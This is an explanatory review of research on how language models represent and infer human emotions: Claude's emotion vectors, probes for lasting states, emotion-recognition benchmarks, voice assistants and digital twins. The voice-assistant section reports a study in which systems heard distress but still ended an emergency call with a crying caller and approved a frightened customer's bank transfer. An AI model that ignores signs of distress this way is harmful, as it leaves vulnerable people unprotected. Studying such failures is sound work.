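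| Source of the vectors | Correlation with valence ratings | Correlation with arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 of 46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, before the first layer | 0.48 | 0.18 |

With only 45 words, the difference between 0.81 and 0.72 could be due to chance. The fixed numbers alone gave about two-thirds of Gemma's valence correlation, and they placed "afraid" and "scared" very close together. A sensible map of emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model understands anyone's feelings, since the fixed numbers already contain much of that map. Arousal was mostly missing from the fixed numbers, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it. But Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the correlation held only in the later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

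The same study gives a reason to be careful about judging a vector by the passages that raise it most. In ordinary documents, at least 52% of Gemma's vectors had their highest reading on a token with no conceptual content. When the document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Some of this may be due to how language models store information, since Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that models often collect the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names.

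### Separating the user from the assistant

The "loving" readings show why it is hard to measure what a chatbot has inferred about its user. A user's message and the reply often have a similar emotional tone, so a high reading might reflect either one. The Anthropic researchers therefore wrote eight messages describing situations to which Claude should react differently from the user. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. In another, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency.

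The researchers took emotion readings at the period near the end of the user's message and at the colon after the assistant's name, the last token before the reply. Across the eight messages, the two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11, and the reading for "loving" rose substantially from the first position to the second in every case. Claude evidently does not just carry the user's emotion over into its own turn.

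The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings across those tokens. Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with this average, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The colon readings therefore mostly reflect what Claude is about to express, and are a poor guide to what it has inferred about the user.

The researchers chose the eight messages to make the two emotions differ, so these figures don't describe ordinary conversations. The correlation of 0.11 would probably be much higher for a user sharing good news. The three correlations are barely mathematically consistent if they all describe the same readings, so the researchers may have used different selections of vectors for the two comparisons.

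### Present speaker and other speaker

Next, the researchers looked for a separate representation of the user's emotions. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and assigned each of the two an emotion at random, for example an excited person and a melancholy assistant. Because the assignments were independent, the researchers could make one set of vectors for each combination of whose turn it was and whose emotion they were measuring. The four sets turned out to be of two kinds:

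| | Person's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| During the person's turn | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| During the assistant's turn | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of "present speaker" vectors were very similar to each other, and so were the two sets of "other speaker" vectors. But the vector for an angry present speaker was almost at right angles to the vector for an angry other speaker, so a high reading on one is little evidence of a high reading on the other. Within each set, the emotions were arranged in much the same way, with fear near anxiety and far from joy. Claude therefore seems to represent the two speakers' emotions separately but with a similar structure.

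The researchers infer that Claude represents emotions in a conversation with its user the same way it does for any two speakers, with neither copy reserved for the user. When they replaced the person and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got almost the same vectors. The vectors from the original stories were also closer to the "present speaker" vectors. The researchers say they cannot rule out a representation specific to the assistant that their method missed.

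Suppose Claude is helping with the card for the sister who got the job. While reading the message, it would represent the writer's disappointment along a "present speaker" direction. Once it started to reply, it would represent that disappointment along an "other speaker" direction, and the "present speaker" directions would represent the warmth of its own words. If a company monitored users' distress with the story vectors alone, it would mostly be measuring the emotion in the assistant's words whenever the assistant was speaking.

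The researchers found signs that the "other speaker" vectors partly represent how the present speaker might react, as well as the other person's emotion. A high reading for an angry user could then mean that the user is angry, that the user needs calming down, or some of both.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The researchers call Claude's emotion vectors "local" because the vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the words Claude is reading or about to write. A person who gets terrible news, by contrast, stays sad for a while, even when reading a cheerful sentence.

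Some context does carry over. In one test, a user said their marriage had been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the reading for "happy" still differed between the two versions while Claude read about the party, and the difference was large again just before the reply. This shows only that the state of the marriage affects how Claude reads news of a party, not that Claude would still represent the user as unhappy if they changed to an unrelated subject.

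The researchers therefore looked for a direction that shows what a speaker feels at every token, whether or not the emotion is relevant then. They created five kinds of dialogue, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state, and trained a single probe on all five to classify the emotion as one of 15. They tested it on the 10% of dialogues held out from training, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

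| What the character does with the emotion | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses it naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Doesn't express it, while discussing a neutral topic | 39% |
| Doesn't express it, while writing a story | 76% |
| Doesn't express it, while discussing other people | 83% |

Even the 39% score is almost six times chance, and it comes from the case closest to a sad user asking about spreadsheets. But when the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, it no longer seemed to detect emotion. The readings were very low throughout, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. The researchers conclude that the probe may have learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

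The results in the table also suggest that the probe did not detect a lasting state. If it had, openly expressed emotions should have been among the easiest to read, but the probe did better on hidden ones and best on characters who were talking about somebody else. A model writing a guilty character who discusses other people may choose people and events that suit guilt, which would reveal the emotion to the probe. The paper does not report a wording-only baseline that would show how much such choices reveal.

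A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe misses. The researchers also suggest that Claude may not need to hold the emotion continuously, because it can look it up. A language model keeps lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it reads. At any later token, attention heads can search the keys for something relevant and copy the matching values. The model can therefore use an earlier message that showed someone was upset, as long as the conversation fits in its context window.

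An earlier experiment in the study fits this explanation. The researchers wrote 16 passages that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the reading for calm rose in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe retrieve a character's belief in a similar way. But the Anthropic researchers offer retrieval only as a possibility, and the readings don't show which attention heads retrieve the emotion or what information they use to find it.

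Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They had two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, reply to emotional messages, and trained a probe to identify each message's emotion from the model's activations during the reply. The probe could still detect the emotion after hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise soon faded.

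The two findings are compatible, because a model's reply depends on the message it is answering. Reassurance and careful explanations are more common in replies to angry people, so a probe could detect the user's anger from the reply even if the model kept no record of it. The reply's own emotion would not be enough, since Qwen3-4B answered anger with anger only 18% of the time. Zhang and Zhong tested their probe on replies like those they had trained it on, not on unrelated natural text, where the Anthropic probe failed.

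Their labels are also unreliable. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, sorted Reddit comments into six emotions and "neutral", rewrote neutral comments to add emotion, and wrote new comments. Fewer than a quarter of the fear examples were unaltered Reddit comments. The paper prints "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as an example of "sadness". A probe trained on such labels partly learns which comments Qwen3-32B labels as sad.

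Zhang and Zhong's probes identified the emotion in the messages themselves with 72% accuracy for the smallest Qwen3 model and 81% for the 8-billion-parameter version, where chance is 14%. Asking the models for the emotion gave 51% and 79%, so for the larger model this worked almost as well as probing. The probes scored at chance before the first layer because they read only the final token, which at that stage carries no information about the rest of the message. That score therefore doesn't show that the words alone carry no information about emotion. Averaging over all the tokens, as Hollowell did, would have been a fairer baseline.

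### Emotion, situation or wording

Even a vector that responds to meaning may not represent what a person feels. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's method cannot separate emotions from the situations that usually cause them. Stories about frightened characters tend to contain something dangerous, so the vector for "afraid" could represent danger rather than fear.

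A second version of the Tylenol test strengthens this objection. The user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, both on the user's words and just before the reply. The Anthropic researchers interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation. It is useful for preventing an overdose but would be wrong as a description of the user's mood.

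Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, tested ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 6,800 short descriptions of events written by real people. Each writer had labelled what they felt as one of 12 emotions or "neutral". One, for example, was proud of having baked a strawberry cobbler. The accuracy of probes for the emotion rose up to the middle layers and then levelled off. When the researchers copied activations from one description into another, the outputs of attention heads in the middle layers were the most effective at making the model name the first writer's emotion.

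The writers had also rated how they saw the event, such as how pleasant it was and how responsible someone else was for it. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals. Tak and colleagues found a direction for each appraisal in the smallest Llama model, removed the part it shared with the other appraisals, and added the rest to the activations at layer 9. Increasing "someone else was responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it made "guilt" more common. Increasing pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". The text stayed the same throughout, so the model's answer depended on something like an interpretation of the event, not only on the event itself. The same changes gave implausible results in the early layers and had no effect in the late ones.

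This is better evidence about people's emotions than invented stories, because the labels came from the people who lived through the events. But Tak and colleagues analyzed only the descriptions for which a model had already chosen the writer's label, which was 40% of them or somewhat more, depending on the model. Their results therefore explain how a model reaches the writer's label, but provide little evidence about the cases where it chose a different one. Each description also had one writer and no conversation, so the models never had to track two people's emotions separately.

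It is easier to rule out that probes are detecting emotional wording than that they are detecting situations. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without emotional vocabulary. A scene about grief describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a photograph and an urn. In six small versions of Llama and Gemma, probes separated these scenes perfectly or almost perfectly from neutral ones, and flagged none of 24 equally detailed neutral scenes as emotional. Probes for the specific emotion scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 1.00 on texts that used emotional words. The drop was largest in the smallest models.

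To check whether the wording gave the emotions away, Keeman searched the scenes for words on lists of emotional terms and found almost none. This is a weaker test than training a classifier on all the words, which could learn that urns go with grief. Barenholtz's word averages also did well on stories that avoided naming the emotion. Keeman's probes might also have learned topics instead of emotions, because each emotion had only three topics. After correction for the number of tests, none of 48 tests found a significant resemblance between scenes with the same emotion but different topics, though there were too few scenes to detect a small effect. Keeman wrote all the scenes, and no independent readers confirmed which emotions they convey.

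Probes trained only on texts with emotional words scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the scenes without them. Of all the results, vocabulary explains this one least well, because a probe that had only learned to recognize words like "devastated" would have had little to detect in the scene at the table with the urn. Together with the first Tylenol test, this makes it likely that models represent something more general than emotional language, although what they represent could still be the kind of situation that people find sad or frightening.

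The best evidence that models assign emotions to particular people comes from the passages with two people and the dialogues with randomly assigned emotions. In both, one text contains two different emotions, and Claude's activations represent which person has which. A representation of only the text's overall mood would not include that information. But the passages named each person's emotion outright, and a model wrote the dialogues to display assigned emotions, so neither shows how well the "other speaker" directions would work for a real user who mentions her feelings only in passing or not at all.

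Researchers could separate the person from the situation by comparing users who react differently to the same event. In one of Anthropic's eight messages, the user's boss has fired them without warning after fifteen years. Most people would be shocked and upset, but one user might have said earlier in the conversation that she was hoping for a severance payment so that she could open a bakery. If Claude tracks her emotion, the "other speaker" reading for "relieved" should be higher during its reply to her than during its reply to someone who loved the job. If it tracks the situation, the two readings should be about the same. The researchers would also have to ask both users how they felt, because the woman with the bakery plans may have been more hurt than her remark suggests.

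## Judging what someone feels from what they write

Most tests of how well language models recognize emotion score a model against other readers' judgments of a text or an answer chosen by the test's designer, not against the writer's own account of what they felt.

### One message, three emotions

Suppose the woman texts her sister, "You got it!! I couldn't be happier for you," before asking for help with the card. The expressed emotion is the one the words convey, here joy. The perceived emotion is the one a reader sees in the message. A friend who knows the woman applied for the same job might see envy. The felt emotion is the woman's own. If asked, she might say she was mostly relieved, because she had started to dread the commute.

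If a model answers "joy", its answer matches the emotion the words express, but not how the friend read them or what the woman felt. A researcher would mark that answer right or wrong depending on whom they asked to label the emotion.

### Agreement with observers

Models agree closely with people when both rate the emotion in the same word or picture. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and four smaller models repeated published studies in which large groups of people had rated words and images. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 to 0.91 for happiness, but only at 0.59 to 0.81 for arousal. Runs of the same model differed less from each other than people did. The comparison used averages over many people, which hide individual differences. One of the word collections dates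 from 1999, so the models may have seen some of the human ratings in training.

Emotional intelligence tests use short stories instead of single words. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

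Three of the five tests cover what someone should do about an emotion. The other two cover what a character feels, and the models scored 78% and 85% on these, compared with 60% and 67% for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for what he is most likely to feel include relief, regret and sadness. The designers took the right answers for this test from appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a typical way of judging an event. Alfonso is fictional and has no real feelings to check the answer against, so the test measures knowledge of what people usually feel.

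Memorized answers probably don't explain the scores. The questions for three of the tests are online, but the models also beat people on a workplace test whose questions are under copyright. GPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult as the originals.

Newer models still agree well with observers when people express the emotion fairly openly. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash rated nine emotions in 450 remarks from therapy sessions. Its agreement with six trained raters averaged 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

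Emotions that a speaker holds back are harder for models to identify. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions written by experts in both Chinese and English. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of apparent emotions but only 32% of hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", while the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction, though both seem defensible. GPT-5 identified 58% of hidden emotions in Chinese, so part of its difficulty in English may come from translation or culture.

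### Agreement with the writers

In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), Shu, Joshi and colleagues collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their feelings, for example after "I feel". They hid the emotion word, asked 14 language models to supply it, and used the writer's own word as the right answer. In one post, where the hidden word was "afraid", someone has won a film role but worries that the director will find out they have no acting experience.

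Without examples to learn from, no model found the exact word more than 32% of the time. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 trained to fill in missing words, scored highest, and GPT-4o scored 31%. Since such a small model did as well as GPT-4o, the score probably depends on guessing vocabulary as well as on understanding emotion.

The task is also hard because the labels include 251 different words, many of them near-synonyms. A model that answers "grateful" gets no credit if the writer wrote "thankful". To allow for this, Shu and colleagues gave each word a profile of ten yes-or-no answers recording whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions, with positive sentiment and with negative sentiment. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile, so the two words count as a match.

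Scored this way, GPT-4o matched 39% of the writers' words, and 44% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. But a profile counts as correct only if all ten answers match. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4o scored 0.71 without examples, compared with 0.32 for random profiles. Many of its wrong profiles were partly right, so its 39% accuracy doesn't mean that it misread six writers out of ten.

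Shu and colleagues also showed three emotion researchers 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different profiles, without revealing whose word was whose. By majority vote, the researchers preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. GPT-4o's wrong answers were therefore plausible, but this doesn't show that the writers were mistaken about their own feelings, because the researchers were also judging other people's feelings.

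People also choose how to present themselves in public posts, so their words are not quite reports of what they feel. Momentary surveys, in which people privately rate their feelings at the time, come closer. Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations*, used 10,108 survey responses from 120 service workers in the United States. Up to three times a day, an app prompted the workers to describe how they were feeling in two or three sentences and to rate their valence and arousal.

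The researchers predicted the ratings from the text both by asking Llama-3-8B directly and by fitting a simple formula, much like a probe, to the activations of several models. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the workers' own ratings.

| Method | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to DeBERTa-large's activations (the best result) | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, no examples | 0.47 | 0.16 |
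| Llama-3-8B, a few examples | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The best method's predictions account for about 42% of the variation in valence and about 16% in arousal (the squares of the correlations). Ogg and colleagues' models also agreed with observers least on arousal, so arousal seems hard to judge from text regardless of who provides the correct ratings.

The formula doesn't seem to have done well by learning the habits of particular workers. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, analyzed essentially the same diaries and tested each formula only on people whose entries hadn't been used to fit it. Their best correlations were 0.65 for valence and 0.36 for arousal. When they averaged the entries and ratings over two weeks, the correlation for valence rose to 0.80, so it is evidently easier to tell how good someone felt over two weeks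 than at a particular moment.

These results probably overstate what a chatbot could learn from ordinary messages, because the app asked people to write about their feelings. Predicting the next rating, as in the SemEval-2026 diary task, is a different problem.

### How well people do

Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how closely an observer's judgement of someone's feelings matches that person's own account. People can be good at this when they see and hear the other person. In *Do you feel me?*, a study of autistic and non-autistic people, viewers who watched filmed narrators had an average accuracy score of 0.91 for sadness and 0.87 for happiness when the narrator was not autistic. Accuracy depends partly on whose feelings the observer is judging, since the scores fell to 0.86 and 0.78 when the narrator was autistic.

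Those scores are an unfair standard for a model that receives only text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the most useful comparison in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, giving people and models the same posts. They asked 123 social media users to upload posts from the past year and mark each one as "neutral" or with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the 729 posts. Six human readers also labelled each post, and three of the six matched the author's age group, gender and race.

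The researchers took a majority vote within each group. In the table, precision is the share of a group's labels that the author also chose, recall is the share of the author's labels that the group also chose, and F1 combines the two. All three are averaged over the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
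| Readers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models did better than people, but they outperformed similar readers only by finding more of the author's emotions, as their labels were no more precise. Some of this advantage may come from the majority voting, because the models generally agreed with each other more than people did, so a vote would have kept more of their labels. Individual similar readers had an average recall of 0.39, compared with 0.29 for their majority vote, although Li and colleagues averaged the two figures differently.

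Both people and models did badly on posts with few emotional words. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Hardly anyone could have inferred all three. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Authors labelled what their posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them, so the labels may differ from what they felt at the time.

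Experts aren't necessarily better than laypeople at judging what someone feels. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares support seekers' ratings of how understood, accepted or cared for they felt with outsiders' ratings of the same thing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, crowd workers' agreement with the support seekers was typically 0.33, while trained experts' was only 0.11. The support seekers gave mostly high ratings, which may have made agreement harder.

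So when a model misses what a writer felt, it often does no worse than a human stranger would. This evidence doesn't show how models compare with a close friend, who might know details the text leaves out, such as the writer's commute.

### What the voice adds

A voice recording contains information that a transcript leaves out, but felt emotion is still hard to predict from it. For *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) collected 12,285 phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States. Participants described their situation, thoughts and feelings, and rated their emotions at the time. When a system trained to predict these ratings was tested on new people, its predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness.

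Most of this signal came from what people said. For contentment, activations computed from the transcript alone gave a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.15 for traditional measures of tone such as pitch and loudness. Counting words in categories such as "positive emotion" gave 0.33, so the language model did only slightly better. When Koch and colleagues hid explicit emotion words, the correlations for the transcript activations fell by only 0.02 to 0.04.

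*Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* reports that the sound of students' voices did track their daily positive and negative feelings. It mostly followed how each student's voice changed from day to day, whereas Koch and colleagues made predictions for strangers. Both findings could be right, since a flat voice tells a listener more if they know how the person usually sounds.

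People reveal even less about their feelings when they are not asked about them. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, an earlier study of speech and typing on phones, found that most of the significant correlations with momentary emotion involved the content of speech, and these were only between 0.11 and 0.25.

Commercial voice assistants may also detect an emotion and then ignore it. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 systems in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026). In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who cries while insisting that nothing is wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five attempts. In another, a frightened customer authorizes an $8,400 bank transfer. The systems approved it 19 times out of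 20.

When Bartelds and colleagues asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened, three of the four systems could usually tell. A language model given only the text never answered yes, so the wording alone did not reveal the emotion. When told not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress, the systems escalated 15 of 20 transfers involving a frightened speaker, but kept the line open for the crying caller in only 1 of 20 attempts.

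*Represented but Ignored* (2026) suggests that such failures can occur even when the tone of voice isn't lost early on. In three of the four audio models it examines, probes could still detect emotional tone in the activations that reach the language model. But both studies concern expressed emotion. Bartelds and colleagues used synthetic voices, so they could not test whether the systems recognized what a caller actually felt.

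### Whether models only know the typical reaction

One explanation for many of these results is that models learn how people usually react to a situation and miss what is particular to the person. Tak and Gratch (2024) tested this in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, using 1,200 descriptions of real events. As in the later study by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, each writer had named their emotion and rated the event, here on 21 aspects. Five readers and GPT-4 then tried to guess the writer's answers.

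GPT-4 agreed with the readers' average more than with the author on 20 of the 21 aspects and on the emotion. It predicted the author's emotion about as well as the readers' majority choice did. The explanation predicts this closer agreement with readers, but the agreement is weak evidence for it, because the average of five people's ratings has less random variation than one person's rating, and almost any sensible judge would agree with it more.

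The agreement scores are better evidence that GPT-4 and the readers tended to make the same mistakes about the author. If their errors were unrelated, their agreement with each other should be roughly the product of their separate agreements with the author. For pleasantness, those were 0.80 and 0.81, which multiply to 0.65, but GPT-4 and the readers agreed at 0.91. For how much effort the event required, the product is 0.21, but they agreed at 0.72. The rule is exact only for correlations, and Tak and Gratch used a slightly different measure, but the gaps are large.

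They may have made the same mistakes because the descriptions left something out. Nobody could infer the woman's relief from her text message, so missing it isn't evidence of how well a model reads. A model would have a weakness of its own only if it missed details that were in the text, and there is some evidence that models do. Shu and colleagues found that models overused a few words, such as "anxious" and "frustrated", where people wrote "restless", "panicked" or "disheartened". When the three emotion researchers preferred a writer's word, their most common reason was that it fitted the surrounding details better. They were more likely to say that GPT-4o's word fitted the definition of an emotion.

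Tak and Gratch also found that GPT-4's ratings followed textbook patterns more neatly than people's did. They used 200 invented stories, each meant to convey one of 20 emotions. A classifier identified the intended emotion 46% of the time from people's ratings of ten aspects of the stories, and 94.5% of the time from GPT-4's ratings. Some of that difference may be artificial, because GPT-4 rated each story eight times with little variation, so the classifier may have learned to recognize individual stories.

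The kinds of extra information about the writer that researchers have given models made little difference, although more information should help if a lack of it is the main problem. When Li and colleagues added the author's age, gender and race to the prompt, the median F1 score stayed at 0.40. These facts describe a group, so adding them may only replace one typical reaction with another. The simulated survey participants in the next section have the same problem. When Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole Reddit posts, which were about 1,000 words longer on average than the excerpts, it found the exact word 34.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the excerpts. Either the extra text seldom contained anything useful about the feeling, or GPT-4o did not use it.

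## Predicting average reactions and predicting one person

A model that can predict only the typical reaction may be good enough for estimating how people feel on average about losing a job to a sister. That estimate doesn't require knowing that one particular woman dreaded the commute. Several of the most striking claims about models predicting human reactions are about averages like this.

### An example with four people

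Suppose four people rate how pleasant they would find three events, from 0 to 10. A model with no information about these people predicts their ratings.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Model's prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your sister gets the job you wanted | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Your train is cancelled | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Friends throw you a surprise party | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

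The model gets every average right, but it can't predict that Ben hardly minds about the job or that he dislikes surprise parties. Averages are easier to predict because personal differences cancel out. For the job, the four people differ from the average by −1, +3, −2 and 0, which sum to zero. In a survey of 400 people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the average will typically be within about 2/√400 = 0.1 points of the average for the whole population. A prediction for one person will typically miss by about 2 points, even if it is exactly the population average.

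Two common ways of scoring predictions would make this model look good. Its average error is 1.3 points on a 10-point scale, which a researcher could report as 87% accuracy. Its predictions for Ana also correlate at 0.95 with her ratings across the three events, because she, like most people, prefers a party to a cancelled train. The researcher would see the weakness only by comparing different people's ratings of the same event, because the model explains none of the differences between them.

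### Predicting the pattern across people

In an *iScience* study that news sites covered in August 2026, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 then estimated the average answer to each question before 600 people answered them. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*. The questionnaires were new, so GPT-4 could not have seen the answers in training.

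The study tested predictions about groups of people. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that "it wasn't one person, but a population-level response". For example, GPT-4 had to predict that more people agree with one statement than with another. This corresponds to the "Average" column in the table.

GPT-4 also estimated how strongly the answers to different questions would correlate, and these estimates matched the real pattern at 0.74 and 0.69. This is closer to knowledge about individuals, because someone who often suspects other people's motives probably doesn't find it easy to trust them. But knowing these correlations helps a model predict a person's answer only if it already has some of that person's other answers. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus estimated such correlations better than most individual laypeople and academic experts. The median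 of the experts' estimates was better than both models' estimates on most measures, probably because the experts' individual errors partly cancelled out too.

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues used language models as experimental subjects instead of asking them for predictions. *Could AI transform mental health research?* (Iraola Iribarren, Euronews, June 2026) described the study as a test of whether models can simulate human emotions. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), the researchers used written prompts to induce seven states, including anxiety, sadness and stress, in six models, among them GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models then filled in psychological rating scales. Their scores fell after a mindfulness text such as a breathing exercise.

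In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026), the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea credits the researchers with checking that a neutral text reduced the scores much less. But sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise. The researchers ran each condition only five times, and they tested just one model for the tendency to complete sentences more negatively after sadness. Aceituno Cea adds that a model might be playing the role the prompt suggests. The results could help psychologists choose which exercises to try on people, but they don't predict how any patient, or even the average patient, would feel afterwards. TU Dresden lists whether the results transfer to human behaviour as an open question.

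### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer new questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They reported that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that this score is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68%, the score is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that twins from another collection, Twin-2K-500, scored 87.7% on a similar measure, although their answers varied much less than people's.

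These scores don't necessarily show that the twins know the individuals well, because a rule that uses no information about the individual scored higher. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicted each participant's answer from the other participants' average answer to the same question. On Twin-2K-500, this rule reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins. It also beat the language model's predictions in the three other collections they examined. The rule works only for questions that other people have already answered, so a language model may still give the best available guess for a new question.

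Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants returned for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, given different amounts of information about each person. The correlations compare different people's answers to the same question.

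| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without GPT-4.1 | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Even with no information about the person, GPT-4.1 scored above zero, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Results varied by question. When people rated how much they felt a lack of control, the correlation was 0.555 with the full set of answers and 0.105 with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues picked this question because the contrast was especially clear, so it isn't typical, but it suggests that earlier answers can sometimes help predict responses to questions about feelings.

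People's inconsistency explains only part of the low correlations. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in people's differences from the average was stable. The twins explained 5.3% of the variation, less than a tenth of the stable part. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. In the table of events, for example, Ben's ratings are only 0.7 points below average overall, so a twin that predicted only this slight gloominess would still be wrong about both the job and the party.

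The twins did use some information about individuals. In the new studies, swapping predictions between participants removed almost all of the small match between twins and people. The records probably contain more information than the twins used. A simple statistical formula fitted to the Twin-2K-500 records explained 15.4% of the variation, although it could also learn from other people's answers to the question being predicted.

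Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the predictions for the new studies. Further training on people's answers made the predictions vary more but match the right individuals less well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models estimated people's personality scores from their writing. Most estimates stayed close to scores typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

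### A model trained to predict people

Chatbots are post-trained to give helpful answers, not to imitate a particular person accurately. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, therefore trained Chiron, a version of the open Chinese model Qwen3.6-35B, specifically to imitate people. Their training and test data contain 288,307 records of people, about 1.4 million answers or choices, and results from 78 social science experiments. The records include questionnaires, essays and social media posts. Some of the training data is artificial, including thousands of first-person stories that another language model wrote to illustrate particular traits.

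Chiron has three tasks: estimating people's traits and states from what they wrote or answered, predicting answers the researchers had withheld, and simulating groups of participants in experiments. The researchers compared it with the original Qwen model, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

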